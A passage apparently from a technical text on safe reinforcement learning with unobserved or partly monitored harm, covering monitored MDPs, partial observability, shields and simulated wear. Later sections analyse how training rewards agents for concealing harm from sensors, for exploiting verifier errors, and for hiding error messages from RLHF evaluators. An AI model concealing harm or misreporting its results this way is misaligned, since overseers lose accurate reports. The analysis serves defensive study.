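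Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the policy is nearly as good as the best cautious policy on all but a limited number of steps. The bound on that number grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times larger for a monitor that works 5% of the time than for one that always works. They also show, in a simpler setting, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

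Kazemipour and colleagues ran one of their tests in a small grid world called Bottleneck. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a treasure chest, 0.1 for gold bars and −10 for a snake. Some other cells also give −10, but the agent can never see that reward. A button switches the monitor on or off, and each step with it on gives a reward of −0.2. Over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the chest, both when the monitor always worked and when it worked 5% of the time, though it learned much more slowly at 5%. The earlier method by Parisi and colleagues kept entering the hidden cells because it never corrected its random initial estimate of their reward. Kazemipour and colleagues note that a pessimistic initial estimate would fix this in the long run.

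The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. Given a correct model of the 5% monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. This is a reason for designers to specify where the sensors work before training instead of having the algorithm learn it.

The algorithm counts visits to each state, so it works only where the states can be listed, and the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment. In Bottleneck, the hidden cells were as bad as the worst case, so the agent lost nothing by avoiding them. It would also have avoided a hidden cell that held a better treasure.

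### Guessing from places that have a monitor

A neural network can instead predict hidden rewards from visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one.

When only the left half of the room had a monitor, the robot watered the plants in both halves about equally well. The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1 that the robot never observed. The robot watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants, even though the two looked different in its input.

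To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. For the most cautious policy, they drew ten of these models at a time and optimised against the worst. In a new test with unfamiliar plants, the original robot watered one type 4.0 times per episode, and the cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often. The cautious robot watered ordinary plants slightly more than the original did. Disagreement between models therefore gives some warning of unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't place a limit on the remaining harm.

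### From hidden rewards to hidden costs

At a fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian loop trains on reward minus λ times cost, so a hidden cost is equivalent to a hidden negative reward. Optimism therefore fails for the same reason as it does with hidden rewards, and the same cautious rule applies: the agent can assume the highest possible cost wherever it has never seen one. But none of these three papers tests a budget. Their guarantees concern total reward, and they don't show that a multiplier that changes during training would settle correctly or that the true cost would end up within a limit.

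The training process also needs a signal for when a cost is missing. In a Mon-MDP, the monitor returns ⊥ when it has no reading. But the warehouse robot's front bumper returns zero after a rear contact, just as it does when there is no contact. To use these methods, a designer must therefore mark rear contact as unmeasured, using the harm-and-sensor table, before training starts.

Recording missing values as zero predictably changes how often an agent asks for monitoring. In another version of the watering task, the robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced missing rewards with zero, the robot always asked, because watering earned a recorded reward of 1 when monitored and 0 otherwise. Replacing missing costs with zero should have the opposite effect. The agent's recorded costs would be lower when it was unmonitored, so training would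 favour avoiding monitoring.

Even with a correct treatment, enforcing a budget can require measurement for longer than learning rewards does. The best policy in Bottleneck switches the monitor off to save the charge, which is harmless once the agent has learned the rewards. A designer who relies on continued measurement to enforce a budget can't let the agent switch the monitor off.

### Measurements that are expensive or harmful

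A designer can sensibly let an agent decide how often to take a measurement that helps it act well. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2022) charged agents for each look at the state of the system. When balancing a pole for 200 steps at a charge of 0.3 per look, the agent learned to look at every second step and scored about 170, compared with 140 for looking at every step. The agent had a reason to look because it would otherwise drop the pole. It would have no such reason to measure the harm it causes, so the designer should decide how often to check costs.

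Observing the state less often can also reduce performance in a way that regret figures don't show. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study agents whose actions each reveal the state with a different probability. Under certain assumptions, regret grows at the same rate as with full observation. But they measure regret against the best policy with equally limited observations, so the result doesn't show that an agent can observe less without losing performance.

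Sometimes the measurement itself changes what happens next. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, model an agent that makes two decisions at each step. It first decides whether to measure a hidden part of the state, and then which ordinary action to take. A measurement reveals the hidden part exactly but may make future states worse. Its value is the sum of two effects:

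- The immediate effect is the gain from choosing an action with knowledge instead of a guess. It is never negative.
- The delayed effect is the change in future reward that the measurement causes. It can be negative and can outweigh the gain.

They apply the model to HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages people to be physically active. Each day the agent can send a survey asking how committed the user is to being active, and can also suggest a walk. Too many of either makes the user less engaged, which makes later suggestions less effective. The experiments used 42 simulated users, each based on data from a real participant, and 50 repetitions of each scenario.

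When surveys did no harm, surveying every day worked best, and the agent that chose when to survey came close. When surveys did harm and commitment had little influence on whether a suggestion would help, never surveying was better. When commitment had more influence, the agent that chose when to survey did best if the harm was slight. If the harm was greater, never surveying was ahead, although the agent that chose when to survey began to catch up as it learned. (The paper's text swaps its names for the two levels of harm, so this follows the layout of its charts.) Never surveying became much worse when the researchers removed the information in the user's ordinary daily activity, which had been a harmless substitute for the survey.

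The true cost in a constraint should include any harm done by measuring. Suppose each inspection does 0.1 units of harm by blocking an aisle, and the budget is 0.02 per step. Checking 5% of steps adds an average of 0.005 per step, a quarter of the budget, while checking every step adds 0.1, five times the budget. A harmful or noticeable check can also change the behaviour it measures. If warehouse staff take more care after an inspection, estimates from spot checks will be correct while inspections continue but too low once they stop.

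### Harm that no affordable measurement reveals

A designer can look for indirect evidence before giving up on measurement. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses the case where the costs are unavailable during training and the only evidence is recordings of people doing the task safely. The method balances caution against reward, so the policy may still take unsafe steps. If the designer finds no evidence good enough to support a limit, they have to forbid the action, assume the worst cost or accept the risk.

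Forbidding an action is the most reliable choice if the action is easy to detect. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) shows how to start with most actions forbidden and gradually allow more. Its algorithm, SABRE, keeps a set of possible safety rules and allows an action only if every rule that fits the labels so far classifies it as safe. The agent uses allowed actions to reach states where the rules classify actions differently, and between episodes a person labels the uncertain actions as safe or unsafe. In theory, the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and the number of labels grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

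This guarantee requires correct labels, a set of rules that includes the correct one, and a policy known to be safe from the start, such as standing still. An action stays forbidden if no one can label it and the remaining rules disagree about it.

Assuming the worst possible cost allows some use of the action. If reversing could do at most 10 units of harm per step and the budget is 0.2, the robot may reverse on up to 2% of steps, or fewer if its other actions use some of the budget. This limits the true harm only if 10 is really an upper limit. If the true figure is 1, the robot gives up most of the reversing it could safely have done.

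| Choice | What the designer needs | Limit on the harm | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the action | A way to detect the action, and a safe alternative | None occurs through that action | All the reward from the action |
| Assume the worst cost | A reliable upper limit on the harm per action | The budget, on average | Much of the reward, if the true harm is small |
| Accept the risk | A reason that the benefit justifies it | None | Possibly nothing, possibly a disaster |

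Accepting the risk can be reasonable for floor wear, where the worst outcome is a repair bill, but it is much harder to justify for contact with people. In either case, the designer should record that the budget doesn't cover this harm, because the training log will show the constraint as satisfied.

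## Training a policy to limit harm it cannot observe

A designer may be able to record all harm during training but have to deploy the robot with few sensors. Training can still teach a policy to avoid a fixed hazard it can't observe, as Hao demonstrated with a simulated arm. A moving hazard is harder to avoid, because the policy has to infer from other evidence whether the hazard is currently there.

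### Acting on partial observations

The standard model for this problem is a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP). It has the states, actions, rewards, costs and budget of a CMDP, plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Reward and cost depend on the true state. The training process receives both, but the policy chooses actions based only on observations.

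One observation can fit several states, so a good policy may need its whole history of observations and actions. If the designer knows the probabilities in the model, the policy can use a belief instead, which is the probability of each state given that history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

P is the probability of moving from state s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the results are scaled to add up to one.

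Suppose another robot is behind the warehouse robot 10% of the time. A microphone picks up a motor in 80% of those cases, and in 10% of the cases when nothing is there. A motor sound raises the belief that the way is blocked from 10% to 47%, and silence lowers it to 2.4%. If reversing earns 1 more than waiting and the budget is 0.02 collisions per decision, the best policies are:

| Rear sensor | When the robot reverses | Extra reward | Collisions per decision |
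|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random, 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Microphone | Whenever it hears no motor | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Camera | Whenever the way is clear, and in a fifth of the other cases | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The harm is the same in each row because training records every collision. Poor sight lowers the reward rather than increasing the harm, as long as training finds the best policy.

A single reading is often not enough to tell whether the other robot is in the way. If its motor was audible a moment ago and has now gone quiet, it may have parked close behind. A policy that uses only the current reading would reverse into it.

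### How much history a policy needs

Finding the best history-based policy is intractable in general, even with a known model. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full history with a window of the current observation and the l observations and actions before it. It treats each possible window as a state of an ordinary CMDP and solves that CMDP with a Lagrangian method.

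The window discards older information. To limit the damage, they assume "filter stability": when two histories lead to different beliefs, each further action and observation shrinks the difference by at least a fraction κ. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the window then changes a policy's expected discounted reward or cost by at most:

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)²

Their main theorem covers K rounds of training. Up to constant factors, the average cost overrun across those rounds is at most the sum of:

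- d′ − d + δ(l), or zero if that is negative, where d is the real budget and d′ is the budget used in training
- the error in estimating each policy's reward and cost from data
- √(log A/K), where A is the number of actions

A similar bound applies to the lost reward. Setting d′ to d − δ(l) removes the first term, in the same way as a safety margin for missed cost. This works only if some policy can stay more than 2δ(l) below the real budget.

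Zaccaria and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee to cover both reward and constraint violation when the agent must learn an unknown CPOMDP. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies that training produces, so the final policy may still exceed the budget. More data also doesn't remove the error caused by a short window.

The bound is also loose at practical window lengths. With γ = 0.9 and an assumed κ of 0.5, a four-step window gives δ = 12.5, which is more than the maximum possible discounted cost of 10. An eleven-step window reduces δ to about 0.1, but with five observations and four actions, it also increases the number of possible windows from about 840,000 to about 10¹⁵, and the method stores a separate entry for each.

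Filter stability fails when an old observation stays important. For example, the warehouse robot might pass a parked trolley and later have to reverse towards it, with no further evidence about whether the trolley has moved. A short window of recent observations would not include the trolley.

### The cost of partial sight in a small grid

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a 7×7 grid with a goal and some unsafe cells. The agent sees one of five labels (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal) rather than its position, and 10% of the time the label is random. Its moves also go wrong at random. Each step in an unsafe cell has a cost of 1, and the limit on discounted cost is 0.692.

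| Policy | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sight, with the limit | Planner with a known model | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Partial sight, no limit | Planner with a known model | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Partial sight, with the limit | Planner with a known model | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Current label only, with the limit | Training, 10,000 rounds | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| Window of two steps, with the limit | Training, 10,000 rounds | 2.750 | 1.023 |
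| Window of four steps, with the limit | Training, 10,000 rounds | 3.329 | 0.929 |

Under the limit, a policy with partial sight earns 18% less reward than one with full sight. A policy with full sight under the limit also earns more than one with partial sight and no limit, so in this grid a better sensor would raise the reward more than removing the limit would.

The planner's results show what is possible with partial observation, but training didn't match them. A longer window improved both reward and cost, yet the four-step policies still exceeded the limit by about a third on average, partly because the multiplier responded to the cost in the window model, which can be lower than the real cost. Shmueli and Shperberg's world model caused a similar problem.

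These runs also used the untightened budget, because κ was treated as unknown. Lowering the training budget for a three-step window reduced both the real cost and the reward. A designer who records the true cost during training can also lower the budget without knowing κ, by measuring the overrun on real episodes and tightening the budget until the overrun disappears.

### Shields that track every possible state

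A limit on average cost still allows the robot to reverse into something occasionally. If that is unacceptable, the designer can add a shield to block unsafe actions. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe a shield for an agent that can't see its exact state. The shield keeps a list of every state that fits the history so far, called the belief support:

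1. Before training, a solver finds lists from which some policy is certain to avoid the forbidden states and will reach a goal with probability one. Carr and colleagues call these lists "winning".
2. At each step, the shield works out which new lists could follow from each action.
3. It blocks an action if any of those lists is not winning.
4. After the agent acts, the shield updates the list and removes the states that the new observation rules out.

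For example, a trolley may be standing in bay A or bay B, both behind the warehouse robot. The shield blocks the robot from reversing into either bay. If a radio message confirms that bay A is empty, the shield allows the robot to reverse into it. The shield doesn't use probabilities, so it blocks bay B whether the chance of a trolley there is 1% or 90%. Designers can therefore build a shield without knowing the probabilities, but it can be very cautious. The list keeps relevant information from any point in the past, so the shield would also account for the trolley that the robot passed long ago.

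The guarantee depends on the solver's model. If the shield only has to avoid forbidden states, the model must include every transition that can happen. Extra transitions make the shield more restrictive but not less safe. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, but the formal definition is correct.) If the shield also has to keep a goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the possible transitions, because the shield could otherwise rely on one that cannot happen to reach the goal. Carr and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible with a less accurate model.

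Both theorems also assume that the forbidden states and the possible observations are specified correctly. If the map leaves out a side door, the shield may treat an aisle as empty when a forklift has just entered it. A faulty message that bay A is empty would have the same effect by removing the true state from the list.

In the experiments, agents given the list without the shield still took unsafe actions during training and sometimes afterwards. Shields could also speed up learning, because agents spent less time on actions that lead to failure. Some agents trained with a shield stayed safe after the researchers phased it out, but their safety was no longer guaranteed.

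A shield doesn't use the recorded cost, so it can also prevent unrecorded harm if the designer has included that harm in the model.

### Harm that an agent feels only while causing it

Sometimes an agent has neither a model of the hazard nor a training record of it. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies a worker or machine whose body wears out at an unknown rate. The agent has an artificial form of nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage. Its signal rises with wear, but only during the work that causes the wear. The agent has one lifetime, and its program doesn't change during it.

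In each period the agent divides its time among several activities. For activity j it has an estimate of the pay, yⱼ, and an estimate of the felt cost, cⱼ. It chooses the time shares aⱼ that solve:

maximise Σ aⱼyⱼ, subject to Σ aⱼcⱼ ≤ τ

The limit τ resembles a CMDP budget, but the agent applies it to its own cost estimates. It learns cⱼ only by doing activity j, and it assumes that untried activities have zero cost.

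Maass's Lemma 1 has two parts. According to part (a), when the limit binds, the agent moves to the best-paid work whose cost it doesn't know. The simplest case is an agent that has tried only activity 1 and found that c₁ is greater than τ:

1. Every other activity has an estimated cost of zero, so the limit reduces to a₁c₁ ≤ τ. The agent can spend at most a share τ/c₁ of its time on activity 1.
2. The rest of its time must go to untried activities. However it divides that time, the estimated cost stays the same.
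3. Only pay distinguishes the untried activities, so all of that time goes to the best-paid one.

The true costs of the untried activities do not affect this choice. In Maass's main simulation, the agent is a floor layer. Laying floors while kneeling has a pay value of 100 and a knee load of 90. When this work hurts too much, the agent switches to laying carpet, which has a pay value of 90 and a load of 75, even though the trade includes work with a load below 20.

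The general statement needs a condition that Maass leaves out, because an agent that already knows a low-cost activity with high reward may choose it over an untried one. Suppose the cost limit τ is 0.38 and the agent knows two activities, one with reward 100 and cost 0.9 and one with reward 90 and cost 0.1. The best mix of these earns 93.5, so the agent spends no time on an untried activity with reward 50.

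Part (b) is that without memory, the limit never binds:

1. The agent chooses its time shares before it receives that period's signal.
2. If it retains nothing, it has lost every earlier reading by the time it chooses. All its cost estimates are zero.
3. The total estimated cost is therefore zero for any choice, which is within the limit. The agent picks the best-paid work every time, as if it had no signal.

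A training loop can have a similar weakness if its cost critic learns only from the current policy's episodes. Once the policy stops taking a harmful action, the critic gets no new data on it. The multiplier may then fall, and the policy may return to the action until new costs push it away again.

### What memory was worth in simulation

Maass ran 2,000 simulated floor layers from age 16 to a maximum of 65. Each body went through its career once under each of these rules:

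| Rule | Works to age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, remembering only the last period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal and lasting memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Gentle work from the first day, no signal | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With the signal and lasting memory, 69.3% of bodies worked longer than they did without the signal and none stopped earlier, but 23.1% had lower output. In a separate run of 1,000 bodies that retained nothing, the signal added no years of work, as part (b) predicts.

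Agents that remembered only the last period went back to the heavy work 6.6 times per career on average, while agents with lasting memory never did. Once the short-memory agents stopped doing the work, they lost the reading that had made them stop.

Adding memory to the signal did not help a simulated care robot that lifts patients. The robot served 51.5 months without the signal, 323.3 with the signal alone and 289.2 with both. The assumption behind the lemma doesn't hold here because the robot can calculate the load of every activity from its motor signals, including activities it hasn't tried, so memory only made it more cautious than necessary.

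Memory mattered most in a simulated fleet in which each machine had one kind of work it couldn't tolerate. Which kind was unknown until an incident occurred, and a machine was lost after its third incident. Trained policies with the signal and memory lost 15% of the machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. But when Maass trained the policies with a different optimiser, those without the memory module lost no machines. They could observe their own previous action and apparently used it to carry the information forward, so removing a memory module doesn't necessarily stop an agent from remembering.

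These results come from one author's simulations and depend heavily on some of the assumptions. Maass set the pay values of the activities himself because he found no outside source for them. The comparison also depends on the worker not knowing which work is gentle. When a work rule limited the heavy work for everyone, the signal and memory shortened careers by 1.02 years on average, and 43.6% of bodies lost time.

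Maass also reports that fixing errors in the experiments never made the effect smaller, which he calls "the pattern motivated debugging produces". As a safeguard, he chose the severity of wear using Swedish records of disability pensions and a test he had fixed beforehand. That helps with the choice of severity, but it doesn't replace an independent test or a test on a real machine.

### A warning signal that comes too late

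The floor layer's signal is useful because it responds early enough to change the work. Maass and Janzen (2026) had earlier studied a weaker signal in *Completion vs Optimality*, using a simulated 49-year bricklaying career. The policy divides each year among seven activities and chooses how hard to work at them. Laying blocks pays best and does the most damage. The policy cannot observe the damage, which is measured from 0 to 1, and training includes no running cost for it.

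The policy does receive a warning signal, but Maass and Janzen consider it informative only once damage passes 0.3. Below that level, damage doesn't reduce pay either. They trained policies with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that have earned more. The careers ended at an average age of 27.8, when damage had reached only 0.16. By the published formula, the signal had risen from 1.00 to 1.09 by then, so it was present but weak. Adding the signal to the policy's input made no clear difference.

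However, every test career ended in dismissal for too little bricklaying, not because of damage. The simulation dismisses a bricklayer who spends less than 15% of the time laying blocks, averaged over five years. The policy's observations didn't include its own record of the past five years, so they didn't directly show how close it was to dismissal.

Maass and Janzen then let training continue past the point of dismissal, with a penalty for every year in which block laying fell below 15%. Careers became shorter, ending at 24.7 on average, probably because the printed penalty is the same at 14% as at zero, so a policy far below the threshold gains nothing by moving closer.

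Fixing the time shares in advance solved the dismissal problem, and the simulated career lasted to age 65 in all ten training runs. The policy then chose only its effort, and in eight of the ten runs it learned to start at maximum effort and slow down later. At the end of the career, the meniscus, the cartilage pad in the knee, retained 0.52 of its condition, compared with 0.79 under a planner given knowledge of the simulator.

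The policy learns this pattern in its first updates because, at zero damage, extra effort raises pay immediately, while the harm it causes lowers pay only years later. An early random policy therefore tends to earn more when it starts with high effort, and the update makes that start more likely. All eight runs that showed this pattern reached maximum initial effort within the first 1% of training. When the researchers set the initial effort low, four of ten runs avoided the pattern, compared with two of ten before.

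Maass and Janzen prove, for a much simpler model, a condition under which the first update favours high effort on average. With the bricklayer's figures, the proof covers careers of up to 10 years, but the experiments used careers of 13 to 49 years, so the proof supports the explanation without establishing it for the simulation. The measure of success is also imperfect. One run preserved 0.846 of the meniscus, more than the planner did, so either the planner's policy was not optimal or preservation is a poor substitute for total reward.

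A second simulation, of a basketball career, gave similar but weaker results. It used the same code, and Maass is an author of both papers, so neither the second simulation nor the floor-layer study is an independent check.

Before training, a designer can test whether a sensor warns too late. For the jolt sensor in the robot's tray, the designer increases the damage in small steps and notes when the reading changes by more than its noise. If the reading changes only at damage levels the policy rarely reaches, the sensor can't guide the policy. The policy should also receive any running total that a rule depends on, such as the share of time spent on an activity.

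### Optimism and pessimism about untried actions

An agent that assumes an untried action has no cost finds hidden harm by causing it. An agent that assumes the worst, like the cautious agents in the previous section, avoids the action and gives up any reward from it. As Maass notes, many safe-exploration methods combine optimism about reward with pessimism about the costs of untried actions.

He tested pessimistic assumptions on the floor layers. Each agent began with an estimate for every activity, equal to the load on a fresh, average knee multiplied by a chosen factor. With a factor of 1.25 and no signal, agents produced 37.0 over a career, compared with 36.1 for agents with the signal and lasting memory, and their careers were about as long. With a factor of 2, agents worked to age 61.6 and produced 35.3. Caution sacrificed little output here because the estimates ranked the activities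 correctly and always left some work that the agent considered acceptable. The same high estimate for every activity would not have ranked them.

If one trial reveals whether an action is harmful, a rough calculation can settle the choice. Suppose the action is harmful with probability q, and a harmful trial counts as a loss of L. If the action is safe, it earns an extra g per step for the remaining T steps. Trying it is worthwhile when:

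(1 − q)gT > qL

With q = 0.1, g = 1 and T = 1,000, the trial is worth running if L is below 9,000. With ten steps left, L must be below 90. If the harm is an injury to a person, the designer might not accept any value of L, and then the agent shouldn't run the trial.

In a simulator, a collision does no real harm, so the agent can be optimistic there and learn which actions would be harmful. This works only for hazards that the simulator includes. In the real warehouse, it is safer for the agent to start out pessimistic, and staged tests with a dummy can replace some of the trials that an optimistic agent would make on its own.

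When a policy cannot observe a hazard, one trial is rarely enough to tell whether an action is harmful. In the microphone example, another robot is behind the warehouse robot 10% of the time. If the warehouse robot reverses ten times at random, it has a 35% chance of hitting nothing, and it would be wrong to then record reversing as harmless. It should estimate the cost of reversing separately for each recent history, such as after silence and after a motor sound, and stay cautious about histories in which it has rarely reversed.

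## Penalising detected harm without rewarding concealment

In the examples so far, each action had a fixed detection rate, so training could exploit differences in detection only by changing which actions the agent chose. But an agent can often do the same harm in several ways, and the sensor may record some of them less often than others. Detection avoidance is behaviour that lowers recorded cost without lowering true cost or tampering with the sensor or its record. Tampering is a separate problem with its own defences. Because a penalty applies only to recorded harm, raising it strengthens the incentive to avoid detection as well as the incentive to do less harm.

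### How training selects detection avoidance

Suppose an overhead camera counts the warehouse robot's contacts. The robot can drive fast down the middle of an aisle, where the camera records 90% of contacts, or fast beside the shelves, where the blocked view reduces that to 10%. Either way, it earns 10 and does 1 unit of harm per step. With a multiplier of 5 on recorded harm, driving down the middle scores 10 − 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and driving beside the shelves scores 10 − 5 × 0.1 = 9.5.

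An early policy might, by chance, choose the shelf side once for every 999 times it chooses the middle. One common type of policy update multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × score), where η is a step size, then rescales the results to add up to one. With η = 0.1, each update multiplies the odds of the shelf side against the middle by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. After 18 updates, the robot drives beside the shelves more often than down the middle.

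The update favours the shelf side by comparing scores, without any plan or intent to hide. It would favour that side just as strongly if contacts there really were rarer.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a similar process in language models trained against a verifier, a program that gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Their verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They treat training as a smooth climb in average reward and ask when q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, grows.

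The result depends on the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each kind of answer more likely. If these directions are s_H for accepted errors, s_G for correct answers and s_N for rejected answers, q grows exactly when:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The product on the left is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The squared term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same, so common errors tend to reinforce themselves. A negative product can outweigh the squared term, so growth isn't inevitable. The pressure on the robot is more direct because poorly recorded harm scores higher than the same harm in full view, while accepted errors only earn the same reward as correct answers.

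As with other unrecorded harm, the training record can't show whether any accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Auditing some accepted answers for correctness makes such a correction possible, if it is strong enough to outweigh the incentive from the verifier's reward. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell while verifier reward rose, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

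### Why a higher price may not help

A simple model shows what happens when an agent can pay to conceal harm. The agent does 1 unit of harm and spends effort e on concealment. The effort lowers its reward by e and lowers the detection rate to exp(−e). At a multiplier of m, the agent's expected loss is:

L(e) = m exp(−e) + e

1. The slope of this loss is 1 − m exp(−e). If m is 1 or less, the slope is never negative, so the agent doesn't conceal anything and pays m.
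2. If m is above 1, the loss is lowest where exp(−e) = 1/m, which gives e = ln m.
3. The detection rate is then 1/m, so the expected penalty is m × 1/m = 1. Adding the effort gives a total loss of 1 + ln m.

The agent loses about 5.6 instead of 100 at m = 100, and about 7.9 at m = 1,000. The expected penalty stays at 1 however high the multiplier is, and the rest of the loss comes from concealing the harm.

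Raising the multiplier still deters some harm, but very inefficiently. If harm earns the agent an extra reward of g, a multiplier above g is enough when concealment is impossible, but it has to exceed exp(g − 1) when the agent can conceal harm. For the robot that earns 10 by driving fast and 3 by driving slowly, g is 7, so the required multiplier rises from 7 to about 403.

Constrained training usually won't raise the multiplier that far, because the multiplier stops rising once the recorded cost meets the budget. Suppose the robot's budget is 0.2, as before. When it drives fast all the time, it records 1/m per step, which reaches 0.2 at m = 5. At that price, harm costs the robot 1 + ln 5 = 2.6 and earns it 7, so it has no reason to slow down. Tightening the budget gives these results, with reward measured after the cost of concealment:

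| Budget | Can the robot conceal? | Final multiplier | Detection rate | Time driving fast | Reward | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 7 | 100% | 20% | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 5 | 20% | 100% | 8.39 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | Yes | 50 | 2% | 100% | 6.09 | 1.0 |
| 0.002 | Yes | 403 | 0.25% | 81% | 3.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.0005 | Yes | 403 | 0.25% | 20% | 3.20 | 0.20 |

The designer would have to cut the budget by a factor of 400 to limit harm as intended. Even then, the robot would waste 1.2 units of reward per step on concealment.

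### When the model fails

The model assumes that enough effort can bring the detection rate as close to zero as the agent likes. Random spot checks that find concealed harm prevent this. If they always catch 5% of the harm, the agent's lowest loss at multiplier m is 0.05m + 1 + ln(0.95m), which grows in proportion to m when m is large. A multiplier of about 45 is then enough to deter the robot, compared with 403 without spot checks. The multiplier reaches that level only if the budget is tight enough. At a budget of 0.2, it stops at about 6.7 and the robot drives fast all the time. The earlier rule, based on the lowest detection rate, gives a budget of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which reduces the true harm to about 0.14.

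The difficulty of concealment matters more than the size of the penalty for harm, m. If each unit of concealment effort adds k to the agent's loss instead of 1, the total loss is k(1 + ln(m/k)) whenever m is above k. At m = 100, raising k from 1 to 10 increases the loss from 5.6 to 33, while raising m tenfold increases it only to 7.9. If k is at least 7, the robot never gains by concealing contacts, and the constraint works as intended. The designer might achieve this with a lower speed limit beside the shelves. If concealment effort adds nothing to the loss (k = 0), no penalty deters the harm.

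Concealment also has to occur during training before training can reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes experiments on arithmetic tasks in which researchers built particular flaws into a checker. The damage depended on the reward from exploiting a flaw multiplied by how often the untrained model triggered it. One flaw cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. A blind spot that the agent cannot reliably exploit may therefore do less damage than its average size suggests, although this result comes from one artificial setting.

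### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares pairs of episodes and picks the better one. Training fits a return function to these choices and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the person sees only part of each episode.

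Let G(s) be the true return of an episode s. The evaluator forms a belief about which episodes could have produced the observations, and judges by the average return under that belief, G_obs(s). If each state always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs(π), instead of the highest true return J(π). The evaluator can make two kinds of error:

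E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimate

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimate

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimate and J_obs are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimate and true return are both lower, so it gives up real value in exchange for a better impression. Neither definition requires intention.

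Lang and colleagues' main theorem compares a policy π* that is truly optimal but not optimal for J_obs with a policy π_obs that is optimal for J_obs but not truly optimal. With deterministic observations, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The argument is short:

1. For every episode, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. For every policy, J_obs − J therefore equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate.
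2. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference goes up.
3. Either the average overestimate has risen or the average underestimate has fallen. A higher overestimate together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A lower underestimate together with the lower J is overjustification.

In the main example, an assistant installs a driver and can then stop, for a return of 1, or try to install a second package. The total return is 11 if the second installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure has a return of −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

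Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. The evaluator then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. This is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| Policy | True average return | Average return as the evaluator judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
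| Install, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimate of 1.5. Hiding errors remains advantageous unless the evaluator believes that the probability of a hidden failure, when the log shows no errors, is above 5/(5 + r), or 83% here.

Too much suspicion of silent logs can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silent logs hide failures values stopping at −4.4, so RLHF selects an open attempt at the installation, which has a true average return of −2.5. Accepting this lower return to avoid looking suspicious is called overjustification.

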